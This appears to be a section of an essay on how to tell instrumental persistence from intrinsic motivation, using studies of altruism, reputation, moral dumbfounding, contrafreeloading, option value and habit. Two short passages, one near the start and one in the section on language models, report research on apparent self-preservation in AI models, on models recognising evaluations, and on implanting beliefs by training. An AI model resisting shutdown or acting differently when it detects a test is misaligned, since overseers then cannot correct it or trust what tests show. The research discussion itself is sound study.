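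Very young children know less about reputation, but they may still have other payoffs for helping. Warneken and Tomasello found that 18-month-olds will cross a room to pick up a clothespin that an adult has dropped, without any reward, with no parent present, and even when they have to leave a new toy. But the children may have been rewarded for helping in the past, or they may want the adult's approval, and these studies do much less than Batson's to exclude such motives. Batson (2009) thought that much of the helping by children and other primates probably did not come from empathy, and that researchers must always consider that it may not be altruistic.

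Observers can overlook a goal in language models too. Some researchers had interpreted models' behaviour in certain tests as a sign of self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* traced behaviour of this kind to the models' attempts to finish their assigned task, though it did not rule out self-preservation. The behaviour disappeared when the instructions made the order of priorities clear. One commenter replied that a model that tries to keep running to finish a task is still reasoning instrumentally, and that this was the worry all along. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", a judgement about the strength of the evidence rather than a probability. The evidence came from only a few studies or narrow experimental settings,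 and the systems assessed dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

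## Doubt that the payoff has gone

Batson's team used sealed envelopes so that students who refused to help Janet would have no blame to fear. That worked only for students who believed nobody would find out. If a student suspected that someone would trace her answer, she still had a reputation to protect, and premise 2 of the argument failed.

Alice may not have heard about the blight, may have dismissed it as a rumour, or may think the report is probably true without being quite sure. Her assistant can tell her about the blight if she hasn't heard, and show her a laboratory test of the vegetables if she doesn't believe it. Any remaining doubt is harder to remove, and it may be enough to keep her eating vegetables for her health.

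### How little doubt is enough

An agent's credence in a claim is the probability the agent gives to it. Let q be the agent's credence that the payoff is still there, V what the payoff is worth to the agent, and c the cost of continuing. An agent who cares only about the payoff, and weighs it by its probability, continues when

q × V > c.

Dividing both sides by V gives q > c/V. If the payoff is worth 100 and continuing costs 2, any credence above 2% that the payoff remains is enough. So someone who is 97% sure that the payoff has gone should still carry on, purely for the sake of the payoff.

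With these numbers, Alice chooses vegetables in all three states of mind. If she hasn't heard about the blight, her credence that vegetables are still healthier might be 90%, and they are worth 90 to her. If she thinks the blight is a rumour, her credence might be 60%. Even if the laboratory test lowers it to 3%, vegetables are worth 3 to her and she gives up only 2 by choosing them, so she still does.

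Raising the cost of the pursuit rules out more of this doubt as an explanation. At a cost of 20, Alice would need a credence above 20% that the payoff remains for it to explain her persistence. But this can also hide a real liking for the pursuit, as the more painful shocks may have hidden some students' concern for Elaine.

It is usually more informative to keep the pursuit easy and strengthen the evidence that the payoff has gone. If Alice eats vegetables only for her health, she should stop when her credence that they improve it falls below 2%. But an observer seldom knows her credence or how much she values her health, and people do not always weigh outcomes by their probabilities. The rule also doesn't cover agents who are certain that the payoff has gone but expect it to come back.

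### Payoffs that came only now and then

Doubt should last longest when the payoff was never reliable. Suppose a writer has sold one in every 20 stories she has sent out, and magazines then stop buying stories without announcing it. She learns very little from a single rejection, because 19 out of 20 submissions failed before. If each submission still had an independent 1 in 20 chance of selling, the probability of n rejections in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which doesn't fall below 5% until the 59th rejection.

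| How often attempts used to pay | Failures in a row before such a run has less than a 5% chance | Payoffs normally expected in that many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every time | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 4 | 11 | 2.75 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2.9 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 2.95 |

If every attempt used to produce the payoff, a single failure is conclusive evidence that the payoff has gone. If only some attempts did, the number of failures in a row needed to raise suspicion is roughly 3 divided by the old chance of success, which is the number of attempts that would once have produced about three payoffs on average.

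Even if editors were still buying the writer's stories at the same rate as before, they would reject 30 submissions in a row about 21% of the time. An observer who watched her collect 30 rejections might therefore be wrong to conclude that she submits stories for the love of it.

Animals show a similar pattern. Extinction, the decline of a learned behaviour after its rewards stop, is slower in animals that used to be rewarded only some of the time than in animals that were rewarded every time. This is called the partial reinforcement extinction effect, and researchers have studied it since the 1940s and 1950s, according to *Affective–associative two-process theory* (2017). Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell (2024), in *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, note that it has been a challenge for many theories of learning. One would expect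 constant reward to build a stronger habit that lasts longer.

The effect makes more sense if the animal is trying to detect a change. Gallistel (2012) argues that animals may have a mechanism for detecting changes in the chance of a reward, and that evolution has had since the Precambrian to improve it, so it could be close to optimal. He regards it as an established experimental fact that the number of trials extinction takes is inversely proportional to the old probability of reward, and he asks whether an ideal detector would show the same relationship. The calculation above gives nearly that result.

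*Reconceptualized Associative Learning* (2025) discusses a case in which food arrives at random moments and then stops. While the food is coming, animals run around looking for it, and they run more when it comes more often. After it stops, they eventually give up. This change is hard to explain by counting disappointments, because food that comes at random has no particular moment at which it fails to appear. An animal could still notice that it has waited much longer than usual.

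Other accounts propose that the animal works out which situation it is in. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (2013) explains that occasional reward makes extinction harder to tell apart from training, because unrewarded trials occur in both. It cites a reinforcement-learning program by Redish and colleagues that used the time since its last reward to tell the two situations apart, and that showed the partial reinforcement extinction effect. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* (2019) likewise attributes the effect to a shift in beliefs about the current state of the world.

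Researchers disagree about what the animal learns during training. It might learn how often food comes, in which case it should be easier to notice that food has stopped when it used to come frequently. Or it might learn something about the unrewarded trials themselves, which is the explanation Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb favour in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*. Their conclusion counts against accounts that rely only on the rate of reward, but it seems less damaging to the idea that the animal doubts the payoff has gone, since an animal that has learned that failures are normal has less reason to think a new failure means anything.

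The decision to continue depends not only on doubt about whether the payoff has gone but also on how much each attempt is worth, which is less when the payoff is unreliable. Suppose again that the payoff is 100 and each attempt costs 2, and that the agent starts with even odds that the payoff has gone. If attempts used to pay half the time, an attempt is worth 50 × q, and the agent should stop after five failures. If they used to pay 1 time in 20, an attempt is worth only 5 × q, and the agent should stop after eight failures, far fewer than the 59 in the table, unless it also counts what later attempts could bring. The agent still continues longer after the rarer payoff, but the difference is much smaller than in the table.

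Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, regard the effect as one of several evolved strategies for surviving in unpredictable environments. On that view, a rat that keeps pressing a lever after the rewards stop need not be estimating anything. It may have inherited a tendency not to give up too soon because that tendency helped its ancestors.

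### Meeting a stranger once

The same possibility arises with human generosity. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can give up a small sum so that the other receives a larger one. Each earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both give than if neither does. When the same people play repeatedly, giving can benefit the giver because the partner may give in return. An experimenter can remove this payoff by having strangers play once, anonymously, so that nobody can repay a player or tell others how that player behaved.

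People often give to strangers even when no return seems likely. *Why humans might help strangers* (Raihani and Bshary, 2015) reviews several explanations, including that people may misjudge whether an encounter is anonymous or unrepeated. Someone who treats a stranger as a possible future partner risks only a small loss by giving, whereas refusing could forfeit years of cooperation if they meet again.

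In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) simulated the evolution of agents facing this choice. In each generation, the program paired 500 agents at random and made each pair's encounter either one-shot or repeated. The only clue each agent received about the type of encounter was a number that tended to be higher in repeated ones. Agents could cooperate by playing tit-for-tat (giving in the first round and then copying the partner's last move) or defect in every round. Agents that earned more left more offspring, and each simulation ran for 10,000 generations.

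In one set of 3,000 simulations, the agents judged the clues as accurately as possible. If an encounter was more likely to be one-shot than repeated, they believed that it was one-shot. Selection could change how often agents cooperated when they held that belief. In the first generation, agents with that belief almost never cooperated, in line with standard theory.

The credence rule shows why this could change. Suppose that giving lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, and that repeated encounters last 10 rounds on average. Two cooperators get 20 each. An agent that defects against a tit-for-tat player gets 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so cooperating yields 17 more if the encounter is repeated. If it is one-shot, cooperating loses 1. Since the agent loses that 1 in both cases, V is 18 and c is 1, and cooperating is the better choice when the agent's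 credence that the encounter is repeated is above 1/18, or about 5.6%. With an average of 5 rounds, V is 8 and the credence has to exceed 12.5%.

The table compares these thresholds with what evolved in the simulations. The thresholds assume a partner who is certain to reciprocate, but the simulated partners were not always certain to do so.

| Average length of repeated encounters | Chance that a "one-shot" belief is wrong | Credence needed to favour cooperation | How often agents with a "one-shot" belief evolved to cooperate |
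|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 16% | 12.5% | 87% |
| 10 rounds | 16% | 5.6% | 96% |
| 10 rounds | 7% | 5.6% | 47% |

In another set of simulations, agents always defected when they believed that an encounter was one-shot, but the amount of evidence needed to convince them could evolve. They evolved to need a great deal. When the benefits of cooperation were modest, they cooperated in about 60% of encounters that really were one-shot and defected in only 1% of repeated ones.

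Both sets of agents end up generous to strangers, but for different reasons. The agents that are hard to convince cooperate because they think they will meet their partner again. In a person, premise 2 would fail and the generosity would be instrumental by aim. The agents that judge the clues accurately have concluded that the encounter is one-shot. They cooperate because they inherited a tendency to do so, and they make no calculation about this partner. A person like that could accept that a stranger will never repay her and want to be generous anyway. Uncertainty would explain why she has the motive, though she may not feel uncertain.

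Delton and colleagues suggest that selection may have produced motives that make people generous even when they see nothing to gain. Their model therefore does not show that generous players in experiments are hoping for repayment. An experimenter would have to measure or change the players' beliefs to find that out. Raihani and Bshary cite experiments in which people cooperated less when encounters would not be repeated or would soon end. People evidently notice, at least partly, that the payoff has been removed, but the generosity that remains could be explained either by doubt that it has gone or by inherited motives.

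A similar doubt could affect experiments on secrecy. Delton and colleagues point out that people can also be wrong about whether anyone is watching, and this mistake can do them serious harm. Some students may therefore have worried a little about blame even with Janet's sealed envelopes. But that worry, like the fear of divine punishment, doesn't easily explain why empathy increased helping.

### Did uncertainty produce the generosity?

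Critics of the model have mostly questioned whether it can explain where human generosity came from. McNally and Tanner objected that it left out more flexible strategies, such as defecting at first and cooperating if the relationship continues. In *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) conceded that including these strategies might shrink the effect, but argued that selection would still favour generosity.

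Zefferman (2014) ran four sets of simulations, and generosity in one-shot encounters did not evolve in two of them. He concluded that an explanation also needs cultural selection, in which groups with useful customs do better than others. Delton and Krasnow (2014) replied in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation* that in those two sets, defecting at the start was advantageous even in a long relationship. An agent then loses nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a single meeting, so their own model also predicts no generosity. They acknowledged that they had assumed cooperation in long relationships and had not tried to explain it.

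*Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) challenges that assumption. Its simulated players choose how much to give, rather than giving all or nothing. Repeated encounters often produced generous players at first. Then strategies spread that answered small gifts with larger ones and large gifts with smaller ones. Strategies that steadily reduced their giving replaced these, and cooperation collapsed. Increasing the number of interactions from 100 to 1,000 made little or no difference. Cooperation was much more robust when repeated encounters within groups were combined with competition between groups.

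Efferson and colleagues also had members of the Ngenika and Perepka groups in Papua New Guinea play a one-shot game. First movers gave more to members of their own group, and second movers also responded more generously. This fits the combined model better than either mechanism alone.

If these critics are right, uncertainty about future meetings was not enough on its own to produce human generosity. That would weaken the evolutionary explanation, but it would not show that today's players believe what experimenters tell them. Efferson and colleagues allow that people may care about their reputations even in anonymous one-shot games. Even if a player's motives came from competition between groups, she can still wonder whether she will see her partner again.

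### The story of Julie and Mark

Psychologists have tried something like a removal test on moral judgement, with condemning an act in place of the pursuit and preventing harm in place of the payoff. Someone who condemns incest only because it does harm should stop condemning it in a case where it does none.

In 2000, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college who decide to have sex once while travelling in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and decide not to do it again. They keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first, 20% of the students said this was acceptable. An interviewer then challenged the others' reasons, mainly by pointing out that nobody had been harmed, but the share who found it acceptable rose only to 32%.

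Haidt called it "moral dumbfounding" when people stubbornly maintain a judgement without being able to support it. He took it as evidence that moral judgements come from quick feelings, such as disgust, and that people usually find their reasons afterwards.

That interpretation holds only if the students believed the act was harmless. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely).

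| Part of the story | Average rating |
|---|---|
| They will keep it a secret | 83 |
| They will not do it again | 37 |
| It will not damage their relationship | 25 |
| It will have no bad consequences for them or those close to them | 20 |

These students did not have to say whether the act was wrong, so they were not defending a verdict they had just given. They found the secret easy to believe but doubted that the act caused no harm.

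Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students much as Haidt's team had. Of the 21 who condemned the act, none changed their mind after hearing the counterarguments, and 15 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, so they looked dumbfounded. Yet when asked, all 21 said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences, and 19 could not believe that the relationship would be unharmed.

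The researchers asked 17 participants why they had stopped citing harm as a reason when they still expected it. All 17 admitted they should not have stopped. Most said they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm would occur. The interviewer's assurances had changed what they were willing to say much more than what they believed.

A final study used surveys given several weeks apart to look for people who had no such reasons. Of 53 students, only 14 both accepted that the act was harmless and thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had condemned Julie and Mark. When interviewers pointed out the inconsistency, one withdrew her condemnation and another gave up the principle. A third said he had only meant that most people disapprove. That left one of the 53 students who was dumbfounded in Haidt's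 sense.

Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, suggest that people could believe every word of the story and still object to the risk. Most people condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, because he could have killed someone. Likewise, Julie and Mark did not know that everything would turn out well. The story removes the harm but not the risk, so people who reason this way still have a payoff even if they accept the description.

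In a version that made the pair first cousins, Stanley and colleagues found that people who thought harm more likely also condemned the act more strongly (a correlation of 0.64 among 238 people). But in their next experiment, condemnation correlated more strongly with disgust (0.80) than with perceived risk (0.61). They then had some people read three ways the act could have caused harm, while others read three irrelevant ways the trip could have been different. Those who read about possible harm rated the act's wrongness at 5.04 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.57 for the others. Thinking about risk seems to affect the judgement, but not by much.

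Someone can also agree with a reason without having acted on it. *Reasons or rationalizations* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a man who refuses to go swimming because getting changed and dried is too much effort. His friend adds that a surfing competition will have made the place crowded, and he agrees. The crowd is a good reason to stay away, but he had decided not to go before his friend mentioned it.

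McHugh and colleagues argue that Royzman's team made this mistake when they set aside everyone who agreed that the act might do harm or that breaking a norm is wrong in itself. In a study of 502 people, 125 said there was nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did. More than half of those 125 had endorsed one of these two reasons for condemning it, so the reasons can hardly have been decisive for them.

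The same study asked people to say whether nothing was wrong, the act was wrong for a reason they could give, or it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Eighty-eight people chose the last answer. When McHugh and colleagues applied the criteria from Royzman's study, 84 of the 502 people remained eligible, and nine of them were dumbfounded. Under McHugh and colleagues' own criteria, a reason counted only if people had also mentioned it without prompting. For reasons about harm, people also had to apply the principle consistently to activities such as boxing. That left 345 people eligible, of whom 69 were dumbfounded.

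The boxing question sets a high standard, because a person can accept that boxers bruise each other and still object to risking a family relationship. Some people also have reasons that they fail to write down. But McHugh and colleagues reasonably object that pointing out inconsistencies in an interview puts people under pressure to remove them. The two sets of criteria put the share of people who condemn the act without a reason at about 2% and 14% of the whole sample, and the true share may well lie between them.

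This dispute makes it important for any removal test to ask people what they believe before asking for a verdict. As Royzman and colleagues acknowledge, people who have already condemned an act may decide that it must have been harmful. Their doubts that it was harmless would be sincere, but would not explain the condemnation.

### Telling a language model that a payoff is gone

An experimenter can easily tell a language model that its points no longer count, but getting the model to treat this as true is harder. Models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested how well models could classify transcripts as coming from tests or from real use. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored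 0.92. A model that recognises that a situation is artificial has reason to doubt other claims made in it, including the claim that a payoff is gone.

Training can sometimes implant a claim more firmly than an instruction can. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) tested whether models used implanted claims when solving related problems, stood by them when challenged, and represented them internally in the same way as ordinary knowledge. Stating a claim in the prompt did not implant it deeply. Training a model on many documents that treated the claim as true often did, although claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile.

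If a model keeps collecting points after being told they are worthless, the experimenter should check whether it uses that information in other tasks. For example, the experimenter could ask the model to advise another player on whether the points are worth collecting. If its advice assumes that they still count, its persistence is not evidence that it values points for their own sake.

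## Continuing in case the payoff returns

Someone can be certain a payoff has gone and still think it may come back. Alice may accept that vegetables are no healthier than ice cream this month, but keep eating them because the blight may end and she doesn't want to get used to ice cream. Premise 3 of the argument then fails, and she is still eating vegetables for her health.

Option value is the value of keeping a possibility open when the future is uncertain. In the simplest case, c is again the cost of continuing, V is the payoff's value to Alice, p is the probability that the payoff returns, and K is the cost of going back to vegetables after a spell of ice cream. V is greater than K, so Alice would go back if the payoff returned.

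If she continues, she pays c for certain and gets V with probability p, so continuing is worth pV − c. If she stops, she pays nothing now, and with probability p she later pays K to get V, so stopping is worth p(V − K). Continuing is better when

pV − c > p(V − K).

Subtracting pV from both sides and rearranging gives pK > c, or

p > c/K.

The option value is pK, which is what she can expect to save by not having to restart. If c = 2, K = 10, V = 20 and p = 0.3, continuing is worth 0.3 × 20 − 2 = 4 and stopping is worth 0.3 × (20 − 10) = 3, so she should continue. If p falls to c/K, which is 0.2 here, the two options are worth the same.

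| Chance that the payoff returns | Value of continuing | Value of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 20% | 2 | 2 |
| 30% | 4 | 3 |
| 50% | 8 | 5 |

V does not appear in the rule because, as long as V is at least K, Alice will collect the payoff if it returns, whether or not she has stopped in the meantime. If V is less than K, she would never restart after stopping, and the threshold would be c/V, as it is for someone who doubts that the payoff has gone.

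The same rule covers a longer wait if the blight has the same chance p of ending each month and Alice doesn't mind when she pays. She expects to wait 1/p months, at a total cost of c/p, to avoid one restart costing K. At 20% a month, she expects to wait five months and give up 10, the same as restarting would cost. At 30%, waiting has a lower expected cost than restarting, so she should carry on for as long as the blight lasts.

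### Firms that operate at a loss

In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, Dixit (1989) worked out a richer version of this problem for a firm whose product sells at a price that follows a random walk, moving up and down unpredictably. The firm pays a lump sum to enter the market and may have to pay another to leave. If it leaves and later returns, it must pay the entry cost again.

An idle firm should enter only when the price is high enough to justify the entry cost, given the risk that the price will soon fall. Because the price may also recover, an active firm should stay until it is low enough to justify giving up its place in the market. Dixit treats each kind of firm as holding an option to become the other, and solves for two prices, one that triggers entry and one that triggers exit.

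Suppose a firm makes one unit a year at a running cost of $1. Entering costs $4 and leaving costs nothing. The interest rate is 2.5%, and the price has no trend but varies with a standard deviation of 10% a year. If the firm expected the price never to change, it would enter above $1.10, which covers the running cost and ten cents of interest on the $4, and it would leave below $1. In Dixit's model, it enters at about $1.47 and leaves at about $0.77.

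At any price in between, the firm keeps doing whatever it was doing. If the price rises from $1 to $1.50 and then falls back to $1, a firm that was idle at the start will be active at the end, although the price is the same. Dixit calls this hysteresis, a term for an effect that outlasts its cause. At 80 cents the firm loses 20 cents on every unit, possibly for years. Someone who saw only the accounts might think the owners loved making the product, when they were continuing in case the price rose.

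Dixit found that hysteresis is significant even when the entry and exit costs are small. If entering cost 40 cents in the example, the firm would enter at about $1.17 and leave at about $0.87. Cutting the entry cost by nine-tenths therefore narrows the gap between the two prices by only a little more than half.

Uncertainty can also make a firm give up sooner. Weeds (1999), in *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, modelled a firm that can't predict what its research project will discover or what a discovery will be worth. Such a firm may abandon the project quickly as profitability declines, sometimes while it still expects a profit. An observer therefore has to know what the agent is uncertain about before concluding that uncertainty favours persistence.

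### Working when food is free

Option value might also explain contrafreeloading, in which animals work for food when the same food is free, since a free supply can run out in nature.

Mishima (2016), in *A review of researches on animal’s “work”*, describes a classic experiment by Jensen (1963). Jensen trained 200 rats to press a lever for food pellets, giving different groups between 40 and 1,280 rewarded presses. He then put a dish of 250 pellets in the box with the lever, and 44% of the rats still earned at least half of what they ate by pressing.

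Inglis, Forkmann and Lazarus (1997), in *Free food or earned food?*, argue that animals work for food to update their estimate of a source that is not the best place to feed now but may unpredictably become so. When the dish of free food is empty, a rat that has kept pressing will know whether the lever still works. In the c/K rule, c is the effort of pressing and K is what the rat loses by having to find a new source while hungry.

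If that is right, an animal should work less when it can get the same information more easily. Bean, Mason and Bateson (1999), in *Contrafreeloading in Starlings*, offered eight starlings a dish of free food and a dish of food mixed with sand, which the birds had to search by probing through a plastic cover. The birds ate more of the free food when the cover was transparent, but more from the sand when it was opaque. The covers were equally easy to pierce, so a simple liking for probing doesn't explain the difference.

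Rats will work for food they don't want. Mishima describes a 1994 experiment by Inglis and Shepherd in which wild rats could press either of two levers for food. The experimenters then devalued the food from one lever by adding an unpleasant drug. At the third measurement, about 40% of the rats' presses were still on that lever, though they ate very little of the food it delivered. Rats that wanted only to eat should have switched to the other lever, but continuing to press makes sense if they were checking whether the food had become safe again.

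Bean and colleagues also tested whether working for food teaches starlings anything useful. Twelve birds fed for three days from dishes with coloured rims. One dish held pure food, two held different mixtures of food and sand, and one held only sand. The experimenters then took away the pure food and filled the other three dishes with sand alone. Nine of the 12 birds went first to the dish that had previously held the richer mixture, compared with the four expected by chance.

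However, birds that had worked more did not do noticeably better. In a later round, among birds that went on to make a choice, eight hours without food reduced the share taken from the mixtures from about 34% to 14%. Yet nine of the 12 deprived birds chose the best remaining dish, compared with seven of the ten that were not deprived. Bean and colleagues suggest that their test may have been too crude, or that some birds learn from fewer samples. If a few samples are enough, the information hypothesis doesn't explain why other birds took so many.

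Jensen's results raise a similar difficulty. Taylor (1972), in *A limitation of the contrafreeloading phenomenon*, points out that Jensen's rats preferred earned food only after more than 640 training presses. If the rats were pressing for information, their preference for the lever should have weakened with training, since a rat that has pressed a thousand times should have less to learn than one that has pressed 40 times. Instead the preference grew stronger, as one would expect of a habit.

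Taylor also failed to reproduce the preference. He trained 25 rats to earn 1,000 pellets and then gave them a choice on 15 days, where Jensen had given his rats only one. Just three of Taylor's rats preferred to work, and the others took more of the free food as the days went on. In a second experiment, which used water instead of food, none of 25 rats preferred to work, and by the end they were taking about 95% of their water from the free dish.

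These results are weaker evidence against the information hypothesis than they seem. Taylor's rats had gone 23 hours without food or water, and most studies find that hunger reduces contrafreeloading. Most of the rats in the food experiment also pressed more towards the end of each 20-minute session, presumably because they were less hungry by then. Their growing preference for free food might mean they had little left to find out.

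The hypothesis can fit such different results because it doesn't specify how much information an animal needs. In 1991 Forkman reported that gerbils did less contrafreeloading when the quality of food sources varied greatly from session to session, and reasoned that information soon goes out of date in a changing environment. Bean and colleagues note that the opposite result would have fitted the hypothesis just as well, since an animal in a constant environment soon has nothing new to learn.

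A free dish also leaves other payoffs in place. A lever or key that delivers food often sets off lights and clicks too. Mishima describes a 1973 experiment by Wallace and colleagues in which pigeons pecked a key for food while free food was available. The pecking almost stopped when the experimenters paired the clicks and lighting changes with the free food instead. But other studies have found that lights and sounds alone do not sustain the work. *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* discusses the further possibility that animals find controlling their surroundings rewarding in itself.

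Pets might gather less information about food because their owners feed them reliably, which would fit the preference for free food that Delgado and colleagues found in cats. In *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference*, Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024) found that 38 dogs were willing to search a fabric mat for food while free food remained, but did not prefer this to eating the free food. A reliable food supply can't be the whole explanation, though, because laboratory rats and farm pigs are also fed reliably, and several of the studies that Rothkoff and colleagues list found that these animals preferred to work for food.

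### Doors that disappear

Researchers can more easily test whether people give up too much to keep an option if they tell them exactly what it is worth. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) had people play a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. Players had a fixed number of clicks. Each click inside a room paid a few cents, with the amount drawn at random, while moving to another room used up a click and paid nothing.

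For some players, all three doors stayed available throughout. For the others, a door shrank whenever they clicked elsewhere, and it disappeared for good after 15 clicks without a visit. One click on a shrinking door restored it to full size.

In the first experiment, 157 players had 100 clicks each. Every room paid 3 cents on average, so the best strategy was to choose any room and stay there. Players whose doors could disappear switched rooms 16.7 times on average and gave up 14% of their possible earnings, compared with 7.5 times and 8% for the others. But they didn't know that the rooms were equally good, so visiting a room before it vanished could have been a sensible way to find out more about it.

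The second experiment reduced the value of that information. Some players had 50 unpaid practice clicks, and others saw a graph of the payoffs and learned that all the rooms had the same average. Both groups switched less than players without this help, but the threat of doors disappearing still increased switching, by an amount that did not reliably differ between the groups. Players whose doors could vanish kept returning to their least favoured room until about click 27 of 50, while those whose doors were safe stopped visiting theirs after about 10 clicks.

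Players might also have overlooked the cost of switching, since a lost click is less obvious than lost money. In the third experiment, Shin and Ariely charged some players 3 cents for every switch and displayed the charge on the screen. The threat still made people switch more, 13.3 times compared with 5.4. Shin and Ariely's list of payoffs shows that the rooms in this experiment paid about 10 cents a click, so the charge raised the cost of switching by about 30%, rather than doubling it as they say.

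The fourth experiment is the most relevant to option value because it changed K. Some players could press a button to bring back a vanished door, either for free or for 6 or 30 cents. The rooms now paid 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents on average, which gave players a reason to settle in one.

For a player in the best room, visiting another door and coming back wastes two clicks, worth about 7 cents (c). When the fee for restoring a door (K) is zero or 6 cents, the visit costs more than the fee, so visiting a door just to keep it open is never worthwhile, however likely the player is to want it again. When the fee is 30 cents, a visit is worthwhile if the probability of wanting the door again is above 7/30, or about 23%. Someone who cared only about option value should therefore have switched most when the fee was 30 cents.

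| Doors | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| Never disappear | 6.1 |
| Disappear for good | 12.8 |
| Disappear, free to restore | 10.4 |
| Disappear, 6 cents to restore | 13.0 |
| Disappear, 30 cents to restore | 12.1 |

Players who could restore a door for free still switched far more than the safe-door group. The size of the fee made no reliable difference. With only 91 players in five groups, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, so the drop from 12.8 to 10.4 may be partly real. But option value can't explain most of the switching.

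Shin and Ariely conclude that people dislike seeing an option disappear, even if they lose nothing by it. A player who visits a shrinking door to avoid that unpleasant feeling is still using the visit as a means, so this conclusion doesn't show that players valued the rooms, or moving between them, for their own sake. The free button doesn't remove the payoff of avoiding that feeling, because the door still vanishes before the button can restore it.

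The players may also have been following a rule that works well elsewhere. People can rarely recover a neglected friendship or an abandoned university course as easily as players can restore a door, so it usually makes sense to act before an option lapses. Switching would then be instrumental as part of a generally useful policy, like refusing an insulting offer from a stranger. If so, players should switch less once they have restored a few doors for free and seen that they lost nothing, whereas a player who simply hates to see doors vanish might not change.

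### Testing for option value

Persistence is easy to explain by option value after the fact, because one can nearly always imagine some chance that a payoff will return. The c/K rule makes the explanation more definite. If Alice gives up 2 now to avoid having to give up 10 to restart later, she should think the payoff has at least a 20% chance of returning. Her assistant can ask her what she thinks the chance is. If she says 5%, the option is worth only 0.5 to her, and she probably has some other reason for eating vegetables.

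Her answer may be unreliable, so it would be better to change p or K and see what she does. The assistant could show her that the blight has ruined the soil permanently, which brings p close to zero if she believes it. Or it could make restarting easy, perhaps with recipes that make vegetables pleasant again after weeks of ice cream. The second method is better in one respect, because Alice doesn't have to trust a prediction. She can eat ice cream for a few days and find out for herself how hard it is to switch back.

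Changing K, the cost of restarting, also helps to distinguish hope that a payoff will return from doubt that it has gone. A doubter's threshold is c/V, so a larger payoff should make a doubter more persistent, and K is irrelevant. Someone keeping an option open should persist more when K is larger, and the size of the payoff doesn't matter as long as V is greater than K.

| Why Alice continues | If the payoff becomes larger | If restarting becomes easier |
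|---|---|---|
| She doubts that it has gone | More willing to continue | No change |
| She thinks it may return | No change | Less willing to continue |
| She wants vegetables for themselves | No change | No change |

A deadline provides another test, because an option is worth nothing once there is no time left to use it. In Shin and Ariely's first experiment, players switched doors less as the game went on, as expected if they were switching for option value. But over the last ten clicks, players whose doors could vanish still switched 1.27 times on average, compared with 0.75 for the others. Many of their doors would have stayed open until the game ended without another visit.

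Persistence may exist because options are valuable even if it ignores K, p and the time remaining, and so isn't aimed at keeping an option open. In *Early life adversity increases foraging and information gathering in European starlings*, Andrews, Viviani and colleagues (2015) moved two-day-old chicks into nests where they were either larger or smaller than the other chicks, and took them into captivity ten days later. Both groups grew equally well and then had plenty of food. As adults, the birds that had been the smallest in the nest spent more time searching sand for food when free food was available. Andrews and colleagues interpret this as insurance against a future shortage. A bird could keep searching in this way all its life without forming any expectation about whether the free food will last, so it might not stop even if an experimenter guaranteed the supply.

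## Habit: conduct that does not consult its payoff

Premise 5, that conduct reflects what the agent wants now, fails for a starling that would search sand regardless of its chance of success. It can fail for people too, because of habit. A habit is behavior that familiar circumstances trigger regardless of how much the agent now values the result. For example, Alice may take vegetables because she is at her usual counter at her usual time.

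### Making a rat's food unwanted

The standard test for habits comes from an experiment that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe the steps:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. The experimenters let the rats eat pellets and then injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several rounds of this, the rats ate fewer pellets. A comparison group had the pellets and the illness at separate times, so these rats had no reason to avoid the pellets.
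3. The rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

Rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed the lever less than the comparison group. They had not learned to press less from pressing itself, since no press had ever produced a pellet they disliked. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets.

In 1982 Adams reported that this ability to adjust depends on the amount of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the devaluation. Rats that had made 500 rewarded presses still pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets.

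The test omits the food because a rat that got a pellet it disliked after each press would soon learn to stop pressing, even if it had started out of habit. *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) reports an experiment in which rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as the others while the levers delivered nothing, but pressed less in a session that delivered pellets.

Omitting the food also means that pressing the lever no longer produces a payoff, so even rats that still want the pellets will eventually stop. The evidence for a habit is therefore that a rat presses as much as one that still wants the food, rather than merely that it keeps pressing.

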